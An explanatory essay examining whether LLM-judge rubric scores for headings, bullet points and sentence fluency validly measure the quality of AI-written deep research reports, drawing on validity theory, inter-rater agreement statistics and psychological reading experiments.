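# Do rubric scores for headings, bullet points and sentence fluency measure the quality of model-written reports?

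## What a style score is and what would make it valid

A deep research report is a long, cited report that an AI system writes after searching for and reading sources. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer systems that write them, and researchers have built many benchmarks to compare the results. The reports are hard to compare because an open question has no single right report. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues point out in *DREAM* (2026) that two experts will write different reports on the same question, and these may be equally good. Benchmark developers therefore grade against a rubric, a written list of criteria with scoring rules. Some criteria cover content, such as whether a report mentions a particular law. Others cover headings, lists, transitions, sentence fluency and layout. The marks for these make up the style score, which benchmarks usually call presentation or readability.

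A judge model usually does the grading, mostly because human grading is expensive. It is a language model that receives a text and a rubric and returns the scores. Even writing the criteria by hand is expensive. According to Ben Avraham and colleagues, the rubrics for one benchmark, ResearchRubrics, took more than 2,800 hours of expert labour.

### From a report to a number

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems revise their reports and uses a simple style score. The judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads each report and answers the same ten yes/no questions, whatever the topic. The score is the percentage of questions answered yes. Two of the questions concern tables and cross-references, and they are excluded when a report has none. A report with neither that gets a yes on seven of the remaining eight questions scores 87.5%.

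*DREAM* uses graded marks and weights instead. Under "organization", the structure of the headings counts for 0.3, the grouping of bullet points for 0.4 and overall coherence for 0.3. A report with marks of 90, 80 and 70 on these gets 27 + 32 + 21 = 80. The judge model scores sentence fluency and "ideas and content" in the same way, and the final score is the average of the three. Because "ideas and content" includes how much information the text carries, the final score is not purely a measure of style.

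Both methods are pointwise, meaning the judge model scores one report by itself. In pairwise scoring, it decides which of two reports is better. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses pointwise scores from 1 to 5 and a five-step pairwise scale from "clearly worse" to "clearly better". It uses pairwise scoring for 120 of its 121 readability criteria and runs each pair twice with the order swapped, because judge models can favour a text for its position. Neither kind of scoring can replace the other, because a report can win every comparison against weak reports and still be poor, and a pointwise score doesn't show which differences between two reports should matter to a reader.

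### Three claims, and the evidence each one needs

Suppose a report scores 95 out of 100 for style. Someone could take that score to support any of three claims. The feature claim is that the report has the features the rubric lists, which are headings in order, bullets that belong together and sentences that connect. The reader claim is that these features help the report's readers. The quality claim is that the report is good overall, including its accuracy.

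Readers can easily slip from the feature claim to the quality claim without noticing, and the theory of educational testing offers a good way to guard against this. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) observes that anyone who interprets a test score is making an argument that leads from the score, through some assumptions, to a statement about a person or a decision about what to do. Validity is the degree to which that argument is plausible. Researchers therefore validate a proposed interpretation or use of the scores rather than the test itself, as Kane (2013) makes explicit in the title *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. The same style score can be valid for the feature claim but not for the quality claim.

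The feature claim needs the least evidence. Researchers have to show that the judge model gives high scores when the features are present and low scores when they are absent. They can compare its scores with those of careful human raters, or scramble a report's headings and check whether the headings score falls.

The claim about readers has to be tested with readers, because checking the judge model cannot establish it. The cleanest design is to give different people the same content in different forms and measure how fast they find a fact, how much they understand and what they remember. Some style criteria already refer to ease of reading, but a judge model's rating of a text as easy to read is still a prediction that needs to be tested on readers.

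The quality claim needs evidence from outside the style criteria, namely checked facts, checked citations, and some measure of whether the report covers what it should. If style scores rose and fell with these across many reports, a high style score would be a fair sign of a good report, but only while the correlation lasted. It might not last, because a system can learn to format well without learning to check its facts. Ben Avraham and colleagues define presentation quality as "independent of content correctness or depth", so the presentation score alone cannot support the quality claim. They call mistaking fluent, well-cited text for sound research the "Mirage of Synthesis".

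Later work breaks Kane's chain into four inferences, which *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* lists as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. For reports, this means that the score has to capture what is on the page, hold up beyond the particular questions in the benchmark, carry over from the benchmark to real reading, and justify the decision somebody bases on it, such as which system to buy or train further. The guide advises collecting evidence on the most doubtful link. Kane complained in 1990 that researchers tend instead to collect whatever evidence is convenient, and at worst treat one easy kind as the whole answer. For style scores, the convenient kind is agreement between a judge model and a few human graders, which is mainly evidence about scoring.

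An LLM judge can grade one criterion well and another badly, so its agreement with human graders on style doesn't show that its other marks are valid. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had GPT-4o grade answers that language models had written for the Polish law exam for National Board of Appeal candidates, and compared its marks with those of the human examining committee. The two gave broadly similar marks for style and use of language. But GPT-4o gave very high marks for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the logic, and the committee did not.

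In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects to Kane's framing on the grounds that the word "validity" covers two incompatible concerns: support for what a score means and support for what people do with it. The objection has some force here, because a style score could correctly show that the headings are good and still be a bad thing to train a model on. Whether one calls that a failure of validity or a separate problem of use, evidence for what a score means is not enough to show that it is suitable for a particular use.

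### Reliability, ceilings and halos

Reliability is how far repeated or independent gradings of the same text agree. Most uses of a score require it, but it is rarely enough by itself. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve judge models score 2,377 student essays repeatedly and found that averaging a judge's scores made the result more stable but did not bring it up to human accuracy. If a judge model always marks long bulleted lists too high, averaging five of its scores reduces the random variation but leaves that error in place.

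Reliability coefficients also depend on the texts as well as the judge. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against ten-item checklists. A standard coefficient of internal consistency, which reflects how similarly the checklist items rank the answers, came to 0.52. Zhu had built the answers and so knew the correct verdicts, and the coefficient computed from those verdicts, which contain no grading error, was also 0.52. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality, so a low value may just mean that the texts hardly differed.

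Style scores often have a ceiling effect, which means that nearly every text gets the top score and the scores no longer help tell texts apart. Chen and colleagues graded first drafts from five systems, and the average presentation scores ranged from 89.6 to 99.9 out of 100. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three Korean language students graded 24 essays by language models and six by school pupils. All 72 spelling marks for the model-written essays were the maximum, so spelling could separate models from pupils but not one model from another.

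The halo effect is the influence of one impression of a text on the scores for its other qualities. A grader who likes the layout may score the argument more generously, or one who likes the argument may do the same for the layout, so the scores are less independent than they look. Psychologists have known about this effect in human raters for a century, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites Thorndike's 1920 work as a reason to have judge models score one criterion at a time. Sunkavalli tried this on essay scores, and it halved the halo effect. It is still unclear whether judge models are more prone to the effect than trained people. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that they might be, but a check that used the same scoring instrument for both found no credible difference.

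The rubric itself can cause a related fault. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge model's verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria it is handling at the same time, even when the text stays the same. A score for transitions might then depend on whether the prompt also includes a question about tables.

### Agreement and chance

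The simplest measure of whether two graders agree is the percentage of cases in which they give the same verdict. The trouble is that graders who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the form given by *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, it is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

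Suppose a judge model and a person each label the headings in 100 reports as clear or unclear. Both label 45 reports clear and another 45 unclear. Of the remaining ten, the model labels five clear and the person labels the other five clear, so they agree on 90% of the reports. Because each labels half the reports clear, they would be expected to agree on half by chance, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

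Now suppose nearly all the reports have good headings. Both graders say yes to 88 and no to two, and they again split on ten, five each way. Agreement is still 90%, but each grader now says yes 93 times in 100. Chance agreement is therefore 0.93² + 0.07², or about 0.87, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. The 90% figure doesn't show that the graders agreed on only two of the twelve reports that at least one of them failed, but the low kappa reflects it.

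Published figures differ in the same way. Wu and colleagues report 86.25% agreement between their evaluator and human preferences, with a kappa of 0.746. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, an older set of chatbot questions, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. These figures imply that chance agreement was roughly 46% for Wu and colleagues' evaluator and 71% on MT-Bench.

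Kappa, though, can fall very low when almost every label is the same, even if the graders are doing fine. For that reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) replaces it with raw agreement and two statistics meant to handle lopsided labels. Since style scores bunch near the top, it seems wise to ask for the percentage agreement, the kappa and the share of texts that passed. None of these measures accuracy, because two graders who both overrate bullet points will agree very well.

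### Two short passages

An invented example brings most of this together. The question is how much of the Earth's water is fresh, and where it is. Here is a formatted answer:

> **Share of water that is fresh**
> - Fresh water: about 12% of the total
>
> **Where the fresh water is**
> - Glaciers and ice caps: about two thirds
> - Groundwater: most of the rest
> - Lakes and rivers: a very small part

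And here is a plain one:

Only about 2.5% of the water on Earth is fresh. Glaciers and ice caps hold about two thirds of that, and most of the rest lies underground. Lakes and rivers hold a very small part, although they supply much of the water people use.

The plain answer gives the right figure, and the other answer's figure of 12% is wrong. Suppose a judge model scores both answers from 0 to 10 on three style criteria and on one accuracy criterion that covers only the headline figure.

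| Criterion | Formatted passage | Plain passage |
|---|---|---|
| Headings | 10 | 0 |
| Lists | 10 | 3 |
| Sentence fluency | 7 | 9 |
| Style score (average of the above) | 9 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 0 | 10 |

The style scores of 9 and 4 are reasonable support for the feature claim. Their support for the reader claim is less clear, because a person in a hurry would probably find the number faster in the formatted passage, but that number is wrong. The scores do not support the quality claim at all.

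The same two passages can rank in either order, depending on how the criteria are weighted. If all four criteria count equally, accuracy makes up a quarter of the total, and the formatted passage scores higher, by 6.75 to 5.5. If accuracy makes up half, the plain passage scores higher, by 7 to 4.5. The two tie at 6 when accuracy makes up exactly a third.

A halo effect raises the weight that accuracy needs for the plain passage to win. If the tidy layout leads the judge model to give the formatted passage 4 for accuracy instead of 0, that weight has to exceed 45%. A ceiling effect lowers it. If both passages had scored 9 for style, the plain passage would have won with any weight on accuracy above zero. Pairwise scoring has the same problem, because a judge model that simply names the better passage is also weighing form against accuracy, and nobody can look up the weights it uses.

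Real rubrics have many more criteria, and their developers choose the weights. In *CompareDR*, readability makes up 20% of a report's total and evidence 30%, but a single false figure in a long report would affect only a small part of that 30%. The rubric in Park and Han's study gave half its points to expression, compared with 10 points out of 45 in the official Korean framework it drew on. The model-written essays scored higher than the pupils' essays overall, and spelling and register alone accounted for 44.7% of the gap, while the pupils did better on creativity of content. The sample was small, and the graders had helped to write the rubric after learning which of an earlier set of essays came from models, so the size of the gap means little beyond that study.

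Adding up weighted marks is also a choice, and it treats criteria as if each contributed independently. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that in real rubrics some criteria are prerequisites for others. A developer who thought that neat bullets around a false figure deserve no credit could make accuracy a condition for earning any style marks, and the formatted passage would then score zero.

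## What the rubrics ask about headings, lists and sentences

The rubric for the two passages about fresh water had three style criteria. Chen and colleagues use ten, all yes/no questions. They adapted eight from earlier benchmarks, mostly by making the wording more specific, and wrote the other two, on lists and consistent terms, because they found nothing like them elsewhere.

### Ten yes/no questions

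One question mentions Markdown, a plain-text notation that uses hash signs for headings, asterisks for bold type and vertical bars between table columns. The last column of the table below shows how much of each question a short program could answer without a judge model.

| No. | Topic | What a yes requires | What a program could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Section order | A logical order that is easy to navigate, and sections that fit the report's purpose and answer the research question | Very little |
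| 2 | Redundancy | Sections that build on one another, with no repetition except purposeful recaps | Copied passages |
| 3 | Lists and tables | Lists or tables, not dense prose, for steps, criteria, comparisons and takeaways | Whether the report has any |
| 4 | Headings | Consistent levels, and parallel names for comparable sections | Skipped levels |
| 5 | Transitions | Short phrases or sentences that explain why the next part follows | The number of linking words |
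| 6 | Cross-references | Clear references, with no missing or duplicate numbers | Most of it |
| 7 | Tables | Clear headers, consistent units and no unexplained blank cells | Most of it |
| 8 | Formatting | Valid and consistent Markdown | Nearly all of it |
| 9 | Sentences | Clear, professional sentences with steady tense and terminology, few colloquialisms and no exaggeration | Undefined abbreviations |
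| 10 | Terms | One name and one format for each term | Variant capitals and acronyms |

A program can find a heading that jumps from the second level to the fourth, or two tables numbered 3, and give the same answer every time, but it can't judge whether a comparison should go in a table. *HoWToBench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese writing benchmark with 1,302 tasks, follows this division, using pattern-matching code to check the format and hierarchy of titles and a judge model to assess structure and paragraphing. Each check gives 0, 5 or 10 points. Chen and colleagues use a judge model for all ten questions, including the mechanical ones.

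The score is the percentage of applicable questions answered yes, so each applicable question has the same weight. Questions six and seven don't apply to every report, so adding a table can change the score. Adding a sound table to the earlier example, which had seven yeses out of eight, raises the score from 87.5% to 88.9% (8/9). A table with one unexplained blank cell lowers it to 77.8% (7/9), even if the rest of the table is exactly what the reader was looking for.

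Most of the questions combine several requirements into a single yes or no. Question nine, for example, covers tense, voice, colloquialisms, exaggeration, terminology and abbreviations. The wording would allow a strict judge model to fail a long report for one slip and a lenient one to pass it with a dozen. Some questions also overlap. A report that uses two names for the same concept can fail both question nine and question ten, which lowers its score by 20 points when all ten questions apply and by 25 when only eight do. Question one also partly measures content, because a judge model has to consider whether the sections answer the research question.

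### Graded scales

With yes/no questions, a report that fails for a few awkward transitions gets the same zero as one with no transitions, but graded scales can separate the two. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to mark structure from 0 to 4. A 4 requires well-organised parts and smooth transitions, a 3 allows some slightly disorganised paragraphs, and a 2 describes a loose structure without natural divisions. A 1 means the logical leaps are so large that readers struggle to follow, and a 0 means there is no discernible structure. The fluency scale combines grammar, word choice, repetition and consistency of style, so a report that is fluent but repetitive has no obvious place on it.

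The prompt instructs GPT-4o to give satisfactory work about 2 and to have substantial reasons for any mark above 3 or below 1. But all four commercial systems in the study averaged more than 3 for both structure and fluency, so either these reports were unusually good or the instruction had little effect. The last item on the form, "Overall, do you like this report?", has answers from "don't like it at all" to "like it very much", and is about preference rather than any particular feature. GPT-4o also returns all the marks in one response, which makes it easy for its judgment on one item to influence its marks on the others (a halo effect).

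Fan and colleagues treat redundancy separately because they say judge models often miss subtle repetition when they assess a complete report. That is a problem for Chen and colleagues' second question, which requires a judge to find repetition in the same way. Fan and colleagues instead have GPT-4o compare paragraphs two at a time, mark each pair from 0 to 4 and average the marks. They leave out the first and last paragraphs and use at most 30 pairs. A report of 20 paragraphs then has 153 possible pairs, so GPT-4o would compare no more than a fifth of them. The average also hides isolated faults. If one pair is identical and scores 0 while the other 29 score 4, the report still averages 3.87.

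*Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests systems that write briefings for sales staff at the software company Salesforce. Its readability score is the plain average of five marks, each from 1 to 5. One mark is for structure and the flow of information, and the others are for fluency, the complexity of the words and sentences, cohesion, and formatting. A report that gets 1 for formatting and 4 for everything else scores 3.4. Information flow and cohesion are hard to tell apart, so a report that jumps around would probably lose marks for both. The right level of complexity depends on the reader, since sentences that suit a lawyer may be too dense for someone about to walk into a sales meeting.

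A rubric's weights help show what its developers thought important. Ben Avraham and colleagues assign about 13% of the writing score to the grouping of bullet points, and 10% each to headings, transitions between sentences, and sentence rhythm. Chen and colleagues' question about lists works out to 10% to 12.5%, depending on how many questions apply. Fan and colleagues do not score lists separately.

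### Criteria written by the judge model

All of these rubrics stay the same from one report to the next. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, argue that fixed rubrics adapt badly to different tasks, so they have the judge model write new criteria for each one. They call the method RACE. It has four fixed dimensions, which are comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. For each task the judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, proposes weights for the four dimensions several times, and RACE uses the averages. The judge model then writes criteria within each dimension and gives them weights that add up to 1. It marks the report and a reference report against the whole list, and RACE combines the two weighted totals:

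final score = report's total / (report's total + reference's total)

A report that earns the same total as the reference gets 0.5, which the published tables show as 50, whether both are excellent or both are poor. If the reference has a total of 8, a report with 4 gets 33, a report with 6 gets 43 and a report with a perfect 10 gets 56. Du and colleagues chose this design because their early trials suggested that judge models give uniformly high marks when they score reports one at a time. The comparison spreads the scores out, but the reference reports all came from Google's Gemini deep research system as it was in April 2025, so a readability score partly measures how a report compares with that system's writing.

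The readability score also becomes harder to interpret. A heavily bulleted report might gain marks on one task and lose them on the next because the judge model may have written different criteria, and finding out why means looking up the criteria for each task. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), by the AI Agent Team of the phone maker OPPO, keeps RACE but puts some formatting requirements in the task itself. Seven experts expanded the 100 prompts with explicit guidelines on matters such as length and presentation format. They also wrote checklists totalling 419 items on structure, depth and factual grounding. If a prompt specifies a table, providing one is a matter of following instructions as well as of style.

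Researchers don't agree on which benchmarks have a style score. Ben Avraham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 extract 48 criteria from four benchmarks and sort them into groups. One of the four groups was presentation quality, defined as how effectively a report communicates its findings, including clear expression, fluent sentences, organised sections and suitable headings. They required every group to draw on more than one benchmark, so each group was bound to look like something the benchmarks share. This grouping counts the "communication quality" criteria of ResearchRubrics as presentation, but Chen and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks lists ResearchRubrics as having no presentation score. The disagreement may arise because experts wrote the ResearchRubrics criteria separately for each question, so the benchmark has no fixed set of style criteria.

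### When a list earns marks

Chen and colleagues say they added the question on lists because it is "essential for penalizing dense paragraphs without proper formatting". None of their ten questions directly penalises excessive use of lists, though a report that breaks a continuous argument into forty bullets could lose marks for its transitions.

The same preference shows in another part of their benchmark, for which two of the researchers wrote 21 sample requests about format to test how systems respond to feedback. Their suggestions include bullet points, subheadings every two or three paragraphs, bold type, pull quotes, section previews and a list of frequently asked questions. The two researchers never suggest fewer headings, less bold type or turning a list back into prose.

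The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the company StepFun, describes a guide with similar preferences, but this one is for people, who compare two reports without knowing which system wrote which. Under readability, they consider whether headings, bold type and summaries make a report "hierarchical and scannable", and whether charts help with complex information. The overall judgement also depends on the request. Clear logic and gradual deepening matter more than varied data when someone wants to learn about a subject, while hard comparisons matter more than elegant text when someone is deciding between options. Factual errors on serious topics such as news and history lead to automatic rejection, however good the layout.

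Ben Avraham and colleagues score how well bullets belong together, rather than whether a report has them. Their judge model gives higher marks to bullets grouped by theme, time order, cause or hierarchy, and lower marks to lists that mix unrelated ideas. But the prompt has no instruction for scoring a report without bullets. Several other criteria refer to "section summaries" and their bullet points, which suggests the developers expected every text to take that form. A judge model given a well-argued essay in continuous prose therefore has to make up a score for bullets the essay didn't need.

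Requirements for lists and for transitions can also pull against each other within one rubric. Suppose a report contains this sentence:

The drought ruined the harvest, so prices rose, and the government banned exports to bring them down.

A system that aims for a scannable layout might turn it into a list:

- Ruined harvest
- Higher prices
- Export ban

The list is quicker to scan, but it leaves out that the ban was a response to the prices. A judge model could pass the list on Chen and colleagues' third question if it treats the three events as parallel items, or fail it on the fifth if it checks for connections between them.

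Genre explains part of the disagreement, since a contract needs numbered clauses and a short story hardly ever needs a list. *HoWToBench* covers tasks from fiction and poetry to reports and contracts, and Feng and colleagues have a language model weight the traits for each task. The weights can be negative, so a trait that helps one kind of text could in principle count against another. *RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also has genre-specific rubrics, which a model uses to filter the human writing that serves as a reference. The two benchmarks share most of their authors, so *RAVEL* is not independent support for judging genres differently.

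However, Fan and colleagues, Ben Avraham and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all grade research reports but treat lists in three different ways, so genre cannot explain the difference. Whether a list is suitable seems to depend more on the kind of content than on the kind of document. Chen and colleagues limit their question to content that is "naturally parallel", which would include the specifications of five batteries but not an explanation of why one of them catches fire. A single report can contain both. That condition makes the question quite reasonable, but its fairness depends on whether the judge model can distinguish parallel items from a chain of reasoning. A yes or no for the whole report doesn't show which passages the model based its answer on.

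### Sentence rhythm and the school traits

The rubrics cover sentences in much less detail than layout, and they rarely mention rhythm. Fan and colleagues' scale requires fluent and accurate language in a consistent, professional style. Choubey and colleagues score fluency and complexity. A report in which every sentence has the same length and structure could score well on both scales, even though many readers would find it tiring.

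Chen and colleagues include a request for varied sentence length among their 21 requests about format, but none of their ten questions gives marks for it, so a system that complies gains nothing directly and may lose a mark. In one of their examples, a simulated user asks for a mix of "shorter, punchier sentences" and longer ones in a profile of the software company Palantir. The revised version drops a paragraph, contains fragments such as "Its milestones unannounced" and describes the company's software as "a digital Sherlock Holmes". A judge model could fairly fail this version on question nine, which excludes exaggeration. The example also shows how easily a system can produce short, dramatic sentences instead of good rhythm.

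The main exception is the rubric by Ben Avraham and colleagues, which gives rhythm and variety 10% of the writing score. Their judge model scores whether sentences vary in length and structure, and whether the prose is "expressive and crafted, not just correct". A separate readability criterion gives high marks to writing that reads smoothly aloud. A judge model that works from text alone can only guess how the report would sound to a person. The two rubrics may also favour different prose, since one judge model could rate a sentence as expressive and another could rate it as exaggerated.

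These criteria strongly resemble the ones schools use. In the United States, many teachers grade pupils' writing with the 6+1 Trait model. Its six main traits are ideas, organization, voice, word choice, sentence fluency and conventions, and the extra one is presentation, or how the page looks. Ben Avraham and colleagues call their three dimensions "Ideas and Content", "Organization" and "Sentence Fluency", the same names that older versions of the school model use. *DREAM* cites no school writing model, so the connection is an inference, but three matching names are unlikely to be a coincidence.

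Rubrics for school essays and for model-written reports use some of the same names for different things. For a school essay, organization is mostly about the opening, the order of the ideas, the transitions and the ending. In *DREAM*, 70% of the organization mark goes to headings and bullet points, which a pupil's story or essay may not have. *DREAM* has no separate dimensions for voice, word choice or conventions. *HoWToBench* is closer to the school tradition in one respect, because it gives marks for openings and endings, although it counts them as content.

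Trained teachers may agree closely about the organization of pupils' essays, but this doesn't show that benchmark scores are reliable, because a benchmark uses different raters, different texts and a different definition of the trait. Pupils' essays also range from a few muddled lines to several orderly pages, whereas most deep research reports have competent headings and grammatical sentences. The work on reliability coefficients showed that scores look less reliable when the texts hardly differ, so a rubric that ranks pupils well could still be poor at distinguishing two commercial systems.

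### Markdown source and the rendered page

A person usually reads a report after an app or website has turned the Markdown into a formatted page. Chen and colleagues put the report into the judge model's prompt as text, so the model receives hash signs and asterisks instead of large headings and bold type. A good page requires valid Markdown, so question eight rightly covers it, but a judge model working from the source can misjudge the page's other qualities.

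If a system writes "##Results" without a space after the hash signs, the most common Markdown standard does not treat it as a heading, and the reader sees the hash signs in front of the word. A judge model may well infer that a heading was intended and count it as one. Conversely, a line of bold text on its own looks like a heading on the page, but a judge model that applies question four literally will find no marked levels. A table with twelve columns can also be impossible to read on a phone even when its source has no errors.

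Developers also change the text before the judge model sees it. Du and colleagues clean up the citation formatting because long or complicated citations can distort the judge model's scores. This makes sense for the other dimensions, but citation formatting affects how readable a report is. A report with a long web address after every sentence is scored on a cleaner text than the one its users read.

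Fan and colleagues grade only text and tables, leaving images and charts for later work, while StepFun's human raters look for charts when the information is complex. A system that explains a trend with a good chart could earn credit from StepFun's raters and none from GPT-4o. Fan and colleagues also had to download the reports by hand from the companies' websites for three of the four systems they compared. If a heading or table was lost during the download, the system would lose marks for a fault that its users never saw.

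## Reading experiments on headings, lists and connecting words

Psychologists began testing whether headings and transitions help readers decades before language models wrote reports. Most participants were students, and most texts were much shorter than a deep research report, so the findings may not fully apply to such reports. The texts were also written by people, but that matters less because readers probably use a heading the same way whoever wrote it.

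Researchers usually express the size of an effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. They call this result d or g. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

### Headings

In *Signaling topic structure via headings or preview sentences* (Lorch, Lemarié and Chen, 2013), college students remembered more of an article's topics when it had headings than when it had preview sentences, but they scored about the same on questions about its facts. The 134 students read an article of roughly 1,500 words about energy. One version had 16 headings, such as "Air Pollution". In the other, each section opened with a sentence that gave the same information, such as "One of the environmental problems is air pollution". The students then tried to list the article's 13 subtopics from memory.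 Those who had seen headings remembered 4.33 on average and the others 3.15, a difference of about half a standard deviation. On 13 questions about facts in the article, the two groups averaged 5.51 and 5.21, which is not a reliable difference.

Unlike that experiment, a second one with 120 students included a version of the article with neither kind of signal. The students outlined the article, and half of them could look at it while they wrote. The table shows how many of the article's 17 topics they included on average.

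| | No signals | Opening sentences | Headings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article in view | 11.75 | 15.50 | 16.20 |
| Article put away | 9.15 | 10.40 | 12.35 |

Compared with no signals, headings improved the outlines by d = 1.16 and opening sentences by d = 0.76; the difference between the two was not reliable. Both effects are large, but headings are unusually helpful for outlining because a student with the article in view could get a perfect score by copying them out. The result also suggests that a report with few headings and good opening sentences could show its structure nearly as well as one with more headings, although it would score lower on a rubric question about heading levels.

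Headings also change which parts of a text people remember. In experiments with 139 students, *Effects of Organizational Signals on Free Recall of Expository Text* (Lorch and Lorch, 1996) found that signals often didn't change how much students recalled but did change what they recalled. *Effects of headings on text recall and summarization*, by the same researchers, found that headings improved recall of unfamiliar topics but not of familiar ones. When students wrote summaries, headings made them more likely to include a topic, and this effect was larger for topics the text discussed only briefly. A system that gives every minor point its own heading may therefore give readers a distorted idea of what matters.

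People who use a long report often want one particular fact, so search is at least as important as recall. In *Effects of headings and familiarity with a text on strategies for searching a text*, Klusewitz and Lorch (2000) filmed students as they looked for answers in chapter-length texts with either no headings or one of three kinds. The students' familiarity with a text affected how they chose pages to look at. Lorch and colleagues cite this and later experiments as evidence that headings influence search too. That is a weaker claim than that headings make search faster, though it would be surprising if good headings didn't.

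The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Schneider, Beege, Nebel and Rey of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which Clearinghouse Unterricht's *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (2018) summarises for German teachers. It covers every kind of signal in learning materials, including headings, bold type, colours and arrows. On average, signals improved retention by g = 0.53. According to the summary, this means that about 70% of learners with signals did better than the average learner without them. Signals also improved transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to new problems, by g = 0.33. Headings and bold type within a text improved retention by 0.71 and transfer by 0.35, although the transfer figure comes from only nine comparisons.

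The learners with signals also took longer (g = 0.30). That may suit a student studying for an exam but not somebody with ten minutes before a meeting. The meta-analysis contains little evidence about the second kind of reader. Of its 139 comparisons for retention, 108 used university students and only four used other adults. It also groups headings with bold type, so the separate effect of each is unknown from these results.

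Researchers disagree about whether signals mainly help beginners. In the meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues, learners with much prior knowledge gained at least as much as those with little. But Richter, Scheiter and Eitel (2016), in *Signaling text-picture relations in multimedia learning*, pooled data from 2,464 participants and found an average effect of r = 0.17, with a benefit particularly for learners with little prior knowledge. They looked only at signals that connect text with pictures, which may explain the difference. The broader meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues therefore seems the better guide to a report's headings.

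The benefit of headings depends partly on the medium. *Communicating headings and preview sentences in text and speech* (Lorch, Chen and Lemarié, 2012) found that headings worked well for outlining a printed text but poorly when software read the text aloud, because the software left out the visual cues. Preview sentences worked in both. A correctly marked heading gives a judge model no information about whether the user will see or hear it.

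The second is quantity. *Text-Signaling Devices and Their Effects on Reading and Memory Processes* (Lorch, 1989) reviewed the earlier research and found that nearly all kinds of signals improved memory for the information they pointed to. But emphasis works by contrast, so bold type doesn't stand out if it is in every line. Lorch and colleagues report that writers should use typographical emphasis sparingly, and they speculate that headings may also lose their effect as they become more frequent. None of Chen and colleagues' ten questions directly penalises too many headings.

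### Lists and scannable pages

In the best-known test of scannable text, John Morkes and Jakob Nielsen made five versions of a website about Nebraska, with the same navigation and basic information, and had people do the same tasks on each. According to Nielsen (1997), usability was 47% higher than in the control version when the text was easy to scan, 58% higher when it was concise, and 124% higher when it was scannable, concise and objective in tone.

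The usability score was a composite that included what people remembered and how satisfied they felt, according to Wylie Communications' *Increases understanding, memory, satisfaction* (2023). One question was about how frustrated they had been. A gain of 47% therefore doesn't mean that people found facts 47% faster or understood 47% more. The scannable version had both bullets and bold type, so the test couldn't isolate the effect of the bullets. Nielsen and Morkes also point out in *Concise, SCANNABLE, and Objective* that the control text was promotional. A plain report leaves less room for improvement.

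The sample passage was very well suited to a list because it named six tourist attractions. The objective version gave visitor numbers for each one, such as 355,000 for Fort Robinson State Park. The combined version was a bulleted list of the six names without the numbers. It is quicker to read but useless to someone who wants to know how popular the attractions were. Conciseness also helped more than layout did. Chen and colleagues' rubric covers repetition, but a report can avoid repetition and still be twice as long as necessary.

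Some Dutch schoolbooks break continuous text into separate lines. *Effects of connectives and layout on text comprehension by beginning readers* describes Land's study of books for pre-vocational pupils, in which only 22% of 1,365 sentences contained words or phrases that marked how ideas were connected. Publishers told Land that they preferred short sentences in a fragmented layout because the texts looked simple, and that they expected pupils to find them easier. They were judging the page by its appearance, much as graders do when they use a rubric for scannable layout.

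How a text looks may not predict how well readers understand it. In *Establishing coherence in schoolbook texts*, Van Silfhout, Evers-Vermeul and Sanders (2014) varied both the connecting words and the layout, with sentences either running on or each starting on a new line. They gave pupils several comprehension tasks, and the effects differed from task to task. A writer who turns an argument into bullet points makes a similar change to the layout, and often drops the "because" and "so" as well.

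This fits the condition in Chen and colleagues' question, which limits lists to naturally parallel content. Nielsen's result supports lists for such content, at least on web pages that people scan for facts. It doesn't support using bullets for a chain of reasoning, like the earlier example of the drought, the prices and the export ban.

### Connecting words and prior knowledge

Psychologists distinguish cohesion in a text from coherence in a reader's understanding. A text is cohesive if it makes the connections between its ideas explicit, for example by using "because" or by using the same name for the same thing throughout. A reader's understanding is coherent if the ideas fit together. Cohesion usually helps coherence, but a reader who knows the subject can supply missing connections.

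They also distinguish two levels of understanding. *Assessing Text Representations With Recognition* (Long, Wilson and colleagues, 2006) describes the textbase as the network of ideas stated in the text, and the situation model as what readers form by combining those ideas with their own knowledge. Someone who has read about the drought and can repeat that prices rose has a textbase, but needs a situation model to predict what will happen if the government lifts the ban.

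*Are Good Texts Always Better?* (McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues, 1996) reports two experiments on science texts. In the first, junior high school students read one of three versions of a biology text, and those with a more coherent or more explanatory version did better. In the second, students read one of four versions that varied in how well they connected neighbouring sentences and linked each part to the overall theme. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the coherent version, while those who knew a lot did better with the least coherent one.

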